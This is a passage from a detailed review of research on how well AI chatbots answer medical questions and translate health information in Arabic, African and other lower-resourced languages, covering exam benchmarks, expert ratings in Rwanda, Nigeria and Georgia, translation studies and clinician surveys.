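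It is less clear how much harm the splitting does. It makes text longer and answers more expensive, as in Kinyarwanda. But DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, splits Arabic about as finely as Llama 3.3 70B, and it did almost equally well in both languages while Llama did much worse in Arabic. Splitting is therefore at most part of the explanation, and good training seems able to make up for it. The African report suggests that tokenisation may explain why Amharic, which has its own script, did well in topic sorting but badly in translation. This is reasonable, but the report does not test it experimentally.

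### Arabic and English on the same exam

Arabic has far more text online than Hausa or Zulu, so Abouzahir and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about the size of the gap in smaller languages. It is more useful for studying how the gap arises. The researchers used 4,989 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, written in Modern Standard Arabic and covering 19 specialties and five years of study. The English versions were uncorrected Google Translate output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

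| Model | Type | Arabic | English translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general | 62.4 | 62.9 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | general | 50.3 | 57.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 42.1 | 57.6 | 15.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 49.2 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Meditron 3 70B | medical | 50.5 | 58.8 | 8.3 |
| Med42 70B | medical | 33.6 | 53.2 | 19.6 |

Most multilingual benchmarks are written in English, so the translation errors are in the other language. Here the English version was the translation, yet the models still did better in English. They evidently had the medical knowledge needed for many of these questions, because a rough machine translation was enough for them to answer correctly.

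The sizes of the gaps are somewhat uncertain, though. The three models with the largest gaps were the 70B models, which the researchers ran in compressed form to fit their hardware. If compression hurts Arabic more than English, it may account for part of those gaps. All the instructions were also in English, because Arabic instructions had produced lower scores in early trials.

The gap between Arabic and English grew as questions became harder in the two models examined for this, DeepSeek-V3.2 (the best performer) and Med42 (the worst). As questions got longer, accuracy fell in Arabic but held fairly steady in English. Both models also did worse on material from the third year of study onwards than on earlier material, and their accuracy dropped more in Arabic. The effect was stronger in Med42.

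The language gap is smallest on short questions, so trying out a chatbot with them can give false confidence. A nurse might type two or three in her own language, such as the adult dose of paracetamol, and get good answers. Her real cases are longer, with several symptoms, a history and a missing test result, and the gap is wider on those.

### Confident and wrong

A clinician who cannot check an answer may go by how sure it sounds. Abouzahir and colleagues asked five of the models to state their confidence with each answer, and compared it with accuracy. The correlation was −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English, so answers with higher stated confidence were, on average, less accurate. This gives no support to the common assumption that a confident answer is more likely to be right. But the result comes from a handful of open-weight models on one exam, which is too little evidence to conclude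 that a confident answer is probably wrong.

A midwife learns that when a certain doctor says "I'm not sure, send her in", the doctor has seen something worrying, and she learns to discount colleagues who are confident about everything. She can learn less from a chatbot's tone. Stated confidence correlated with accuracy about as poorly in English as in Arabic, but more of the Arabic answers were wrong, so a user who accepts whatever sounds sure would accept more errors in Arabic. If she checks only the hesitant answers, she may miss errors in the confident ones. The experiment measured stated confidence, not tone, but there is no obvious reason why polished wording should be a better guide than a number the user explicitly asked for.

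The other natural safeguard is to ask for an explanation, but the results were erratic when the researchers told the models to explain before choosing. Llama's score in Arabic rose from 42.1% to 46.3%. Meditron's fell from about 51% to 29%, and DeepSeek's fell from 62.9% to 45.9% in English while rising slightly in Arabic. One likely reason for the falls is that the models had only 70 tokens for the explanation and answer together, about 45 words of English or 30 of Arabic, so some may have run out of room.

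The drops in accuracy therefore don't prove that explaining makes a model worse. More worryingly, the researchers read the explanations and found many in which the reasoning was medically plausible but the chosen option was wrong. A health worker who reads a sensible account of malaria in pregnancy could easily take it as support for the drug named at the end, even if that drug is the wrong one.

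### When the user speaks

Many people speak to their phones instead of typing. In much of Africa this can be a necessity, because people often learn to read and write in English, French or Portuguese rather than the language they use at home.

When separate software first turns the speech into text, any transcription errors occur before the text reaches the language model. The model cannot check the text against the recording, and if the faulty text makes sense, nothing in the answer will look odd.

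The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the software inserts many words that nobody said. A transcript with a low rate can still be unsafe. Suppose a woman says, "The baby has not moved since yesterday", and the transcript leaves out "not". The error rate is 14%, or one word in seven, but the omission reverses her meaning and hides an emergency.

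In *Afri-MCQA*, the test of African cultural knowledge, the four small open-weight models correctly answered only about 2% to 5% of the spoken open-ended questions in African languages. These models process audio directly, without a separate transcription step. To find out why they failed, the team tested them on two simpler tasks, identifying the language and transcribing the speech. The two Qwen models identified the correct language out of 15 only 2% to 4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Word error rates for the open-weight models ranged from 85% to over 100%. The models failed mainly because they could not recognize the words in the questions, rather than because they lacked cultural knowledge.

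Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better. It recognised the languages almost perfectly, transcribed them reasonably well, and scored about the same for spoken and typed questions.

The failures are likely to carry over to medicine, since a model that cannot understand a spoken question about food will not understand one about fever. Gemini's success is less certain to carry over, because the speakers were paid annotators who read prepared questions clearly. A patient in pain in a crowded clinic, using drug names and local words for symptoms, is harder to understand, so a voice system for clinics would need its own test.

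### Translating the question first

The cheapest remedy is to translate the question into English first, which a clinician can do with a free app. The Arabic experiment measured the benefit directly, because its English questions were unedited machine translations. Llama 3.3 gained 15.5 points and Med42 gained 19.6, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost nothing. Translation helps mainly when the model is weak in the original language.

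Arabic exam questions are an easy case for translation because they use the standard written language and the answer is only a letter, so nothing has to be translated back into Arabic. A clinician needs translation both ways, often from everyday speech. The African report found that Google Translate and Meta's translation model NLLB generally scored higher in languages with more available text, so translation helps a Wolof speaker less than an Arabic speaker, even though the gap in Wolof is wider.

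Translation can also remove the most important clue, as with the "sleeping" baby in the invented case. A model that reasons better in English will still be working from the wrong facts.

### Reasoning in two languages

Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Med-CoReasoner*, tried to keep the benefit of English without losing the original wording. Their system translates the question, and the model reasons through it separately in English and in the local language. The model then reduces each line of reasoning to an ordered list of medical concepts, such as "severe frostbite", "dry gangrene" and "cellulitis". The system starts from the English list and adds concepts from the local one. It then looks up related passages in medical reference works, and the model writes the final answer in the user's language.

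Gao and colleagues report an average improvement of 5% across three benchmarks, with larger gains in Swahili. On the medical questions of Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam set, GPT-5.1's score in Swahili rose from 79.2% to 87.6%, and its lag behind Spanish shrank from 6.5 points to 1.9. DeepSeek-3.2 rose from 68.1% to 82.2%. Qwen3-30B, which started at 51.0%, did not improve on these questions, although it gained 12 points on a harder set where it started at 27%. The Swahili half of the process may add little when a model's Swahili is very poor.

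The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. On the harder exam questions, English reasoning was especially important for the less-resourced languages. In long written answers, removing the local-language reasoning hurt performance most, particularly in Swahili and Yoruba. This suggests that translation alone is not enough, but the evidence is weaker because GPT-4o marked the written answers. Four doctors also compared 40 pairs of explanations from the system and from plain GPT-5.1. They judged the system's version safer in 40% of pairs and equally safe in 50%. They worked in Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, and saw only questions that both systems had answered correctly, so the comparison did not test for harmful wrong answers in Swahili.

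When the system combines the two lists, it adds a local concept only if that concept is similar enough to something in the English list. A regional spelling or name for a known disease would be added, but a local idea with no English counterpart would be left out, even though the method is meant to preserve that kind of knowledge. The model might still pick up the idea from the original question, which is included in the final step.

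In another check, the researchers deliberately matched some French concepts to the wrong English ones. Mismatching ten concepts lowered GPT-5.1's score only from 77.4% to 75.5%, still above the 72.8% it scored without the system. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that, in French at least, most of the benefit doesn't depend on matching the concepts correctly.

The method takes extra time and money because each question requires a translation, two rounds of reasoning, two rounds of extracting concepts, a search and a final answer. Gao and colleagues recommend it for cases that are not urgent, which would exclude the woman with the fever. A nurse with a free ChatGPT account could not set it up herself, so somebody would have to build it into an app for her.

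### Supplying documents

Retrieval means searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. It can fill gaps in what the model learned, but someone has to choose the search language. Yeginbergen and colleagues compared the options using web searches that aimed to supply ten documents per question. In the mixed condition, half were meant to be in English and half in the language of the question. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for their nine models.

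| Documents supplied | Spanish | Basque | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 |
| English | 77.2 | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| Language of the question | 75.6 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| Half and half | 76.2 | 76.0 | 75.7 |

With mixed documents, Basque and Kazakh caught up with Spanish. (The paper prints 40.4 for Kazakh documents alone, which is the average only if one model's 70.4% counts as zero. The figure above is recalculated from the nine scores.)

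Documents in the local language did little good by themselves, partly because there were few to find. About 18% of the Basque searches and 22% of the Kazakh ones found nothing, compared with 1% in English. With Google instead of the main search service, more than half of the Basque searches found nothing. Surprisingly, replacing some English documents with Basque ones still added almost 8 points. Perhaps the Basque texts helped the models connect the terms in the question with the English evidence, but the experiment did not test this. Eight of the nine models did better in Basque with mixed documents than with English ones alone, and the ninth did equally well. Mixed documents also did better when the team used Google.

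The test had only 125 questions. The paper reports that every comparison with the no-document scores was statistically significant, which cannot be right, because some scores did not change. The exams were also public, so a web search may turn up the question itself, with a doctor's explanation of the answer. A patient's case has no answer key online, so the gain in a clinic could be smaller.

Documents can also lower accuracy. MedGemma 27B scored 76.8% in English without documents and 72.0% with web documents. The researchers found that models with 70 billion or more parameters often lost accuracy in well-resourced languages, possibly because the documents conflicted with what the models had already learned. In Basque and Kazakh, the large models improved with the mixture. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 53.6% to 81.6% in Basque.

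For a clinic, the quality of the sources may matter more than their language. About 19% of the material from the English searches came from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and 11% from Wikipedia. In the other languages, both figures were below 0.03%. The rest came from other websites, and exam scores don't measure whether the advice on those sites suits a rural health post. A health ministry could avoid the open web by supplying its own treatment guidelines. Gao and colleagues supplied reference works and some African health material in this way, but retrieval still slightly lowered scores in Swahili and Italian. It is therefore worth testing in each language whether adding documents helps.

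### Further training

The most thorough remedy is to change the model. Yang and colleagues took four small open-weight models and trained them further on medical questions and answers translated into 12 languages. For two of them, each with 4 billion parameters, they added worked reasoning from a much larger model, after filtering out inconsistent reasoning. The average score of MedGemma-4B rose from 42.0% to 57.3%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 43.8% to 62.2%. This is also the best evidence that scarce training material causes part of the language gap, because scores rose when the researchers added material.

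The averages hide large differences. The next table shows Qwen3-4B's results before and after training on two of the six question sets: MedNLI, which has inference questions based on hospital notes, and HeadQA, which has questions from Spanish health-care exams.

| Language | MedNLI before | MedNLI after | HeadQA before | HeadQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.3 | 90.0 | 76.5 | 71.7 |
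| Spanish | 73.4 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.4 |
| Swahili | 17.8 | 76.9 | 19.3 | 43.5 |
| Zulu | 15.0 | 64.6 | 9.7 | 39.4 |
| Yoruba | 11.0 | 65.0 | 16.3 | 39.8 |
| Wolof | 18.5 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 41.7 |

After training, this small model scored far higher on MedNLI in Wolof than GPT-5, which scored 43.2%. Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from better medical ability. Before training, the model scored 11% in Yoruba, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so just learning to answer in the required form would have raised its score.

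The training questions also came from the same collections as the test questions, and the same system translated both. If that system writes strange Wolof, the model has learned to read that kind of Wolof. HeadQA may be a better measure of medical knowledge, and the trained model still got most HeadQA questions wrong in all four African languages.

Some of the gains came with losses in other languages. On HeadQA, Qwen3-4B lost 13 points in Spanish, the exam's original language, and MedGemma-4B fell from 62.6% to 43.6%. The overall average doesn't show these losses, but a hospital that treats both Spanish and Wolof speakers would want to know about them before switching models.

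Yang and colleagues trained their models on a server with 16 high-end graphics processors, which a technology company would consider modest but most health ministries would find expensive. Once trained, a model this small is cheap to run, which helps where connections are slow or patient data must stay in the building. The team can't release the weights because the training data included material derived from real patients' hospital notes, and the rules on that material prevent it. The code and most of the data are public, so another group could repeat the work. That group would still have to test its models on the kind of open questions health workers ask, because Yang and colleagues used only questions with fixed answers.

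## Expert ratings of answers and translations

Clinicians have rated written answers to questions from health workers in Rwanda and patients in Nigeria, and to dental cases in Georgian. Translators and bilingual health professionals have rated translated medical texts. These ratings reflect practice more closely than exam scores do, but they also depend on what raters like and what they miss.

### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

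Rutunda and colleagues recruited 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda, who recorded 5,609 usable questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases. One question is about a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kg, who has been speaking loudly during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The health worker has taken her somewhere quiet and asks what else to do.

Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered 5,422 of the questions, about 270 each. Five models, all released by early 2025, answered them too. Four senior doctors, working in two pairs with a supervisor each, then rated the answers to a random sample of questions. For every question they scored one clinician's answer and all five models' answers from 1 to 5 on 11 measures:

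- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- medical knowledge
- reasoning
- irrelevant content
- omissions
- how severe any harm could be
- how likely harm was
- clarity
- fit with local conditions
- demographic bias

When the two doctors in a pair differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer. The team dropped 18 of the 524 sampled questions because the doctors could not settle their differences. That left 506 questions, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda. The table shows the models' average scores in English. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.

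| Model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2 Flash | 4.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 | 1.06 |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 3.99 | 0.86 |

All five models scored significantly higher than the local general practitioners and nurses. Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, who therefore averaged about 3.7. The gap ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 points depending on the measure. The clinicians' scores also varied more by topic. The nurses averaged 4.08 on maternal and newborn health but only 3.24 on family planning, while Gemini-2 stayed between 4.32 and 4.63 on every topic.

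The models were also far cheaper. An answer cost $0.0035 on average in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, because Kinyarwanda takes more tokens. A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43, about 1,550 times as much as a model's English answer, and a nurse's cost $3.80. Rutunda and colleagues think consultancy rates inflated the human prices, but the models' price leaves out the work of preparing the questions. Nurses earned about $0.48 for screening each question and linguists about $1.13 for reviewing it, together about 460 times the price of a model's English answer. The raters earned $9.17 for each question and answer, which is too much for a country to have every answer checked this way.

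The preparation probably helped the models, which received complete questions with corrected wording and a standard instruction that a nurse with a free chatbot account would not think to type. Her message might also leave out a vital fact, as in the invented case of the pregnant woman. Each exchange was a single question and answer, so neither the models nor the clinicians could ask for a missing fact. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that health workers might not follow good advice.

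### Longer answers and higher ratings

The clinician's reply about the distressed woman, roughly 75 words long, suggests post-traumatic stress disorder and says she needs a psychiatrist. Gemini-2's reply is about 600 words long, with headings. It recommends water, a breathing exercise and reassuring phrases in Kinyarwanda, says she may be hungry, and recommends referral near the end. Unlike the clinician's reply, it gives the health worker something to do immediately, but it is a lot to read next to a patient in distress.

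Rutunda and colleagues noticed that the raters seemed to prefer the models' fuller, more structured answers. The general practitioners scored fairly well for leaving out irrelevant content (4.02) but much lower for including everything important (3.38). The rating scheme came from *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. That paper had already noted that longer answers may have raised the model's ratings.

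The Rwandan clinicians had good reason to be brief, since they earned a fixed fee per answer and wrote hundreds of them. The raters could probably also tell which answers came from people. The article doesn't mention hiding the source, and even if it was hidden, a 600-word answer with headings would look different from one that a busy doctor dictated.

Length can bias ratings, but it can also reflect quality. An answer that leaves out a danger sign is worse than one that includes it, and is usually shorter. A fairer test would limit the models to the length of the doctors' answers or pay the doctors to write longer ones.

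An older study found the same pattern. In March 2024, Munnee and colleagues had 36 health workers in Lagos answer 15 questions from women about pregnancy, newborns, contraception and sexually transmitted infections. Each worker answered every question twice, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians rated the 1,080 answers without knowing which ones were written with ChatGPT.

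ChatGPT raised the ratings on all six measures. The median rose from 3 to 4 for completeness, empathy and overall preference, but stayed at 4 for accuracy and safety, where the gains were smaller. The answers also grew from about 75 words to 120, and the clearest gains were on the measures where extra words help most. Raters may also have been able to tell from the length which answers were written with ChatGPT. Because everyone answered without ChatGPT first, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

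Eight women who were not clinicians, all fluent in English and six with degrees, compared a sample of the answers in pairs. They trusted the ChatGPT-aided version more in 60% of comparisons and found it easier to understand in 58%, even though its language scored as harder on a standard formula. The model is long out of date and everything was in English, so the study is more useful as evidence about the raters than about current chatbots, and it provides no evidence about Hausa or Yoruba.

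### What an average score can hide

Asking questions in Kinyarwanda lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.15 points, but they still scored higher than the clinicians. This average covers only four models, because Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The article is also inconsistent about DeepSeek R1. The ratings include its Kinyarwanda answers, but the cost analysis excludes it on the grounds that it could not work in the language.

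A loss of 0.15 points may be harmless, depending on how it is spread across the answers. Suppose that every English answer scores 4.6. The Kinyarwanda average might be 4.45 because every answer is slightly clumsier. But it would be almost as low if 24 out of 25 answers scored 4.6 and the other scored 1 on everything. A health ministry could accept clumsy wording, but not one disastrous answer in every 25.

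GPT-4o and Gemini-2 had almost the same average score in English, but GPT-4o's scores had a larger standard deviation, and DeepSeek R1's a much larger one. A few bad answers among many good ones would produce this kind of spread, although the spread doesn't prove that there were any. Rutunda and colleagues have published the individual ratings, so anyone can count the low scores on the two measures of harm.

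Even so, 105 questions are too few to rule out rare failures. A model that made no critical failures on them could still have a true critical failure rate of nearly 3%. The two sets of scores also come from different questions, so one batch being harder may explain some of the 0.15-point difference. Dropping the 18 questions on which the raters could not agree may also have removed some of the most worrying answers, since doctors are especially likely to disagree about whether an answer is dangerous.

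The Lagos ratings support that suspicion. Munnee and colleagues measured agreement among their four clinicians on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians agreed much more about which answers they preferred overall (0.77 with ChatGPT's help and 0.72 without) than about which were safe (0.50 and 0.44, the lowest of the six measures).

### Antibiotic advice in Georgian

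Marking each answer against a treatment guideline can reduce the role of raters' personal taste. Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, did this in Georgian, which has its own alphabet and little text online. They wrote 20 dental cases, half of which called for an antibiotic. A medical translator put the cases into Georgian, a second translated them back as a check, and seven practising dentists commented on the wording.

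In September 2026 the team gave every case to the free versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, in both languages. This test is much closer to informal use than the Rwandan one, because a Georgian dentist with a free account would be using the same products. Two dentists marked the answers, mainly against Scottish guidance, because the team found no Georgian national guideline. The table shows how many answers matched the guidance. The totals differ because some parts of the advice do not apply to every case.

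| Part of the advice | English | Georgian |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to prescribe an antibiotic | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| First-choice drug | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Dose and frequency | 26 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Length of the course | 25 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Referral and warning signs | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Everything correct | 57 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The overall gap between English and Georgian answers is 18 percentage points, but it would have been wider if more of the patients had needed an antibiotic. When the patient needed none, every answer in both languages matched the guidance. When the patient did need one, 27 of 30 English answers were fully correct, compared with 16 of 30 Georgian answers.

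Most of the difference between the Georgian and English answers comes from the choice of co-amoxiclav, a broader antibiotic than the plain amoxicillin or similar drug that the guidance prefers. Georgian answers named a drug outside the guidance in nine cases, and in eight of these the drug was co-amoxiclav. The marking rules then counted the dose and length as wrong too, which explains the poor results in those rows. Where the drug was acceptable, the dose was wrong in two Georgian answers and one English answer.

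Co-amoxiclav would probably cure these patients, but it is a broad antibiotic, and using one when a narrower drug would work encourages resistant bacteria. Clinicians in many countries routinely prescribe it for dental infections. When Alkhanishvili and colleagues counted the nine choices that fell outside the guidance as correct, the gap shrank to 5 points, which could be due to chance, so the Georgian answers were hardly worse if judged only by direct harm to the patient.

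The choice of a Scottish standard cannot explain everything, however, because the same chatbots followed it when asked in English. Their Georgian training text may reflect how dentists in the region prescribe, a possibility that Alkhanishvili and colleagues mention but did not test. If so, the language of the question can change which country's prescribing practice the answer reflects, and a dentist would have no way of noticing.

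They also listed six dangerous errors in advance, such as giving a penicillin to a patient with a known severe allergy or failing to send a patient with a threatened airway to hospital. None of the 120 answers contained any of these errors, but with only 60 answers per language, the true rate in each language could still be as high as 6%. The cases also stated the important facts clearly, which made them easier than a case where the patient never mentions the allergy.

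The dentists knew which language they were marking, and the team clarified some marking rules after seeing the first results. In the cases that needed no antibiotic, 26 of 30 English answers and 22 of 30 Georgian ones offered a back-up prescription in case the patient got worse, and the team counted these as correct under a lenient rule. Counting them as wrong would have reduced the fully correct totals to 31 in English and 24 in Georgian. English would still have scored higher, but both scores would have been poor.

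### When software judges the translation

Expert raters are hardest to find for the languages that need them most. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tried to validate translations without them. They had four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2) translate 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer from English into eight languages. Two of these languages, Tagalog from the Philippines and Haitian Creole, each make up less than 0.01% of a large public collection of web text.

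The team's main tool was LaBSE, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a score, where 1 means the texts have the same meaning. The team used LaBSE in every check except the comparison with professional translations.

| Check | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | The English original and the same model's translation back into English | Tagalog 0.950, Haitian Creole 0.955, Spanish 0.954 |
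| Professional version | The model's translation and a professional translator's, using a different score | 0.837 in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, 0.879 in well-resourced languages |
| Another back-translator | As in back-translation, but with a different model translating back | Almost no change (0.001 lower on average) |
| Agreement between models | The four models' translations of the same leaflet | 0.937 in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, 0.945 in well-resourced languages |
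| Borrowed words | The share of 213 English medical terms that stayed in English | Tagalog 68%, Haitian Creole 24%, Spanish 21% |

Each check was meant to cover a weakness in another. Back-translation tests whether the meaning survives translation in both directions, but a model might correctly translate back its own odd phrasing, so the team had other models translate back as well. Comparing the models with one another avoids back-translation. Counting borrowed words tests whether the Tagalog translations scored well only because they kept so much English. Across Tagalog and Haitian Creole together, translations that kept more English did not score higher.

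These checks cannot support Anyaegbuna and colleagues' conclusion that the models reliably preserve medical meaning in both well-resourced and smaller languages. The two smaller languages did worse in the comparison with professional translations, by a statistically significant margin. Back-translation found no significant difference, but as the researchers note, that does not show that there is none.

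LaBSE gives one score to a whole text. If a leaflet says "do not take ibuprofen" and the translation loses the "not", a bilingual nurse would notice, but the score might barely move. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss invented doses and reversed instructions. In a separate test, they shuffled the sentences of the English leaflets, and the score fell to 0.81 even though every statement was intact. The measure is evidently sensitive to sentence order, which matters much less to a patient than a missing "not".

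When the models translated the professional translations back into English, the scores ranged from 0.928 to 0.942. Three of the four models scored above this range with their own translations, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.987. These higher scores are more likely a sign of more literal translation, which is easier to turn back into English, than of better translation. A professional who rewrites a sentence so that a Haitian mother will understand it would score lower.

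Agreement between models is weak evidence too, because models trained on much the same web text can make the same mistakes. The leaflets and their official translations are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. All the translation was from English, but a health worker who uses a chatbot to interpret for a patient also needs it to translate everyday speech into English. The researchers say their data cannot justify dropping human review of important medical documents.

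### When people judge the translation

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), professional translators found far more cause for concern. The team divided 34 sets of discharge instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given families into 148 sections. Translators scored a machine version and a professional version of each section without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay or impair care, or harm the child.

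| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One error turned a feeding tube into a "test tube" in an instruction to check its position before each feed. Another turned a warning about changes in sensation after surgery into one about changes in "poetry".

These figures are for Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation program from Microsoft, not a chatbot. The hospital used it partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent things. Newer chatbots may do much better in Somali. The professional column is still useful for any such test, because it shows that human translations contain serious errors too. A family that cannot get a professional translation in time may have to choose between a machine translation and English, and at 92% the machine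 translation could be more dangerous.

The translators' results for Vietnamese and Chinese are hard to reconcile with the LaBSE scores. Anyaegbuna and colleagues' models scored 0.953 in Vietnamese and 0.942 in Chinese, about the same as in Spanish. The models may have improved that much, or the leaflets may have been easier to translate than a doctor's notes to a family. LaBSE may also miss the kind of error that the translators caught. Scoring the same translations with LaBSE and having translators rate them would settle the question.

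*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024 on translating four short sets of emergency department instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional translator per language scored the results without knowing which tool had produced them. In Albanian, the smallest of the three languages, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.75 out of 5, Copilot 3.56 and Google Translate 3.19. Copilot and Google Translate both made potentially harmful errors, often with medical abbreviations, and ChatGPT-4 made none. These results are encouraging, but they prove little about safety because the test used only four texts of about 100 words each.

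A larger test comes from Timor-Leste, where Tetun is an official language. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate medical questions and answers from English into Tetun, and a professional translator do the same for a sample of 100 texts. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated both versions without knowing which was which. Gemini averaged 4.18 out of 5 for medical accuracy and 3.86 for fluency, compared with 4.53 and 4.33 for the human translator. The raters agreed with each other less about Gemini's translations than about the human ones.

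Such scores are much easier to interpret when reviewers also rate a human version. The reviewers in *HealMed* rated only machine translations, so their scores have no human benchmark. In Tetun, even a professional's translation scored well below 5, so the professional's score is a more realistic standard, and Gemini's accuracy was about a third of a point below it.

de Jesus and Nunes also calculated a common automatic score that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human version. It rose from 23.5 to 26.7 out of 100 when they removed accents and apostrophes and replaced hyphens with spaces. The medical content had not changed at all. Spelling varies in Tetun, as it does in many languages that people seldom write, and an automatic score can mistake that variation for error.

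*Spotlighting healthcare frontline workers´ perceptions on artificial intelligence across the globe* reports that specialists in Pakistan judged answers about maternal health from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a customised GPT-3.5 and Meditron-70B. For every model, most of their criticism was about the poor Urdu. They often praised Meditron's answers for their detail, but objected that it stated the risk of death in a frightening way without mentioning what could reduce that risk. They warned that such an answer could mislead women who are able to give birth vaginally.

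## Surveys of how clinicians use chatbots

The number of patients whom a chatbot's bad answers can affect depends on how often clinicians ask it about a patient. In low- and middle-income countries, nearly all the evidence on this comes from surveys, most of which instead measure how many clinicians have used a chatbot for any purpose. Suppose, hypothetically, that a district has 100 clinicians who each see 30 patients a day, 22 days a month, and that 50 of them use ChatGPT. A survey would report 50% whether each user asks about one patient a month, so its answers could affect 50 cases a month, or about one patient in ten, so they could affect 3,300.

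### What "using ChatGPT" can mean

In several surveys, the same people answered both a broad and a narrow question, which shows how much the wording matters. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* covers 25 of the 42 eligible cancer doctors in Luxembourg in 2026. *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology* covers 111 specialists, most of them in Türkiye. *Global Health care Professionals' Perceptions of Large Language Model Use In Practice* (Ozkan, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) covers 115 health professionals in 21 countries, who were reached through emails and social media in the spring of 2023. *ChatGPT in healthcare* (Cherrez-Ojeda, Gallardo-Bastidas and colleagues, 2026) analyses 747 replies to a survey shared through an open web link between May and September 2023, 82% of them from Ecuador.

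The largest of these surveys is the medical publisher Elsevier's annual *Clinician of the Future*. The 2025 edition had 2,206 respondents in 109 countries, according to Elsevier's *How AI is revolutionizing clinician workflows*. The figure on clinical decisions comes from FOX 10 Phoenix's *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds*.

| Respondents | Broad question | Narrow question |
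|---|---|---|
| Oncologists in Luxembourg | Used a language model for any purpose: 100% | Used one for clinical decision support: 20% |
| Gynaecological cancer specialists | Used ChatGPT professionally: about 67% | Used it for any one direct clinical purpose: 17% at most |
| ChatGPT users in 21 countries | Used it in clinical practice: 47% | Used it for suggestions on diagnosis or treatment: 22% |
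| Clinicians in Elsevier's 2025 survey | Used AI for work: 48% | Used AI to help make clinical decisions: 16% |
| Health professionals, mainly in Ecuador | Ever used ChatGPT: 32% | Used it for patient triage: 2% |

The narrow figure ranges from about half to one fourteenth of the broad one, so readers can't apply a standard discount to headlines about "use". The drop in Ecuador is exaggerated because the narrow figure there covers only triage (deciding which patients need care first), which is one kind of clinical use. The phrase "in clinical practice" is also vague, because it includes a doctor who has ChatGPT polish a referral letter without asking it for any medical advice.

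Changes in survey wording can also create false trends. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, 97% of AI users had used general tools such as ChatGPT. The 2026 report gives 56%, but counts only people who use such tools "frequently or always". The two figures are therefore not evidence that clinicians have given up general chatbots.

### India and Bangladesh

Elsevier surveyed 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries between the end of 2025 and early 2026 for its report *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). The sample size comes from Knowledgespeak's *Elsevier report highlights nurse exclusion in clinical AI adoption*. Worldwide, 49% of clinicians surveyed used AI for work. Of these AI users, 34% often used tools made for clinical work, up from 22% a year earlier.

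According to a summary by Omnicuris (2026), an education platform for doctors, 48% of the Indian doctors surveyed used AI at work. Of these, 54% frequently or always used general tools, and 26% regularly used clinical ones. Among the Indian nurses surveyed who used AI, 71% relied on general tools.

The 54% often quoted in headlines is a share of the Indian doctors who used AI. They were 48% of those surveyed, so about 26% of all the Indian doctors surveyed often used a general tool for work. Elsevier's *Elsevier survey finds Indian clinicians embracing AI and trusted clinical tools* (2026) lists this work as medical research, professional education, patient communication and documentation, so the 26% should not be read as the share who consult ChatGPT about their patients. Worldwide, doctors also used general tools mainly for research and education, and nurses for improving their skills and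 educating patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*.

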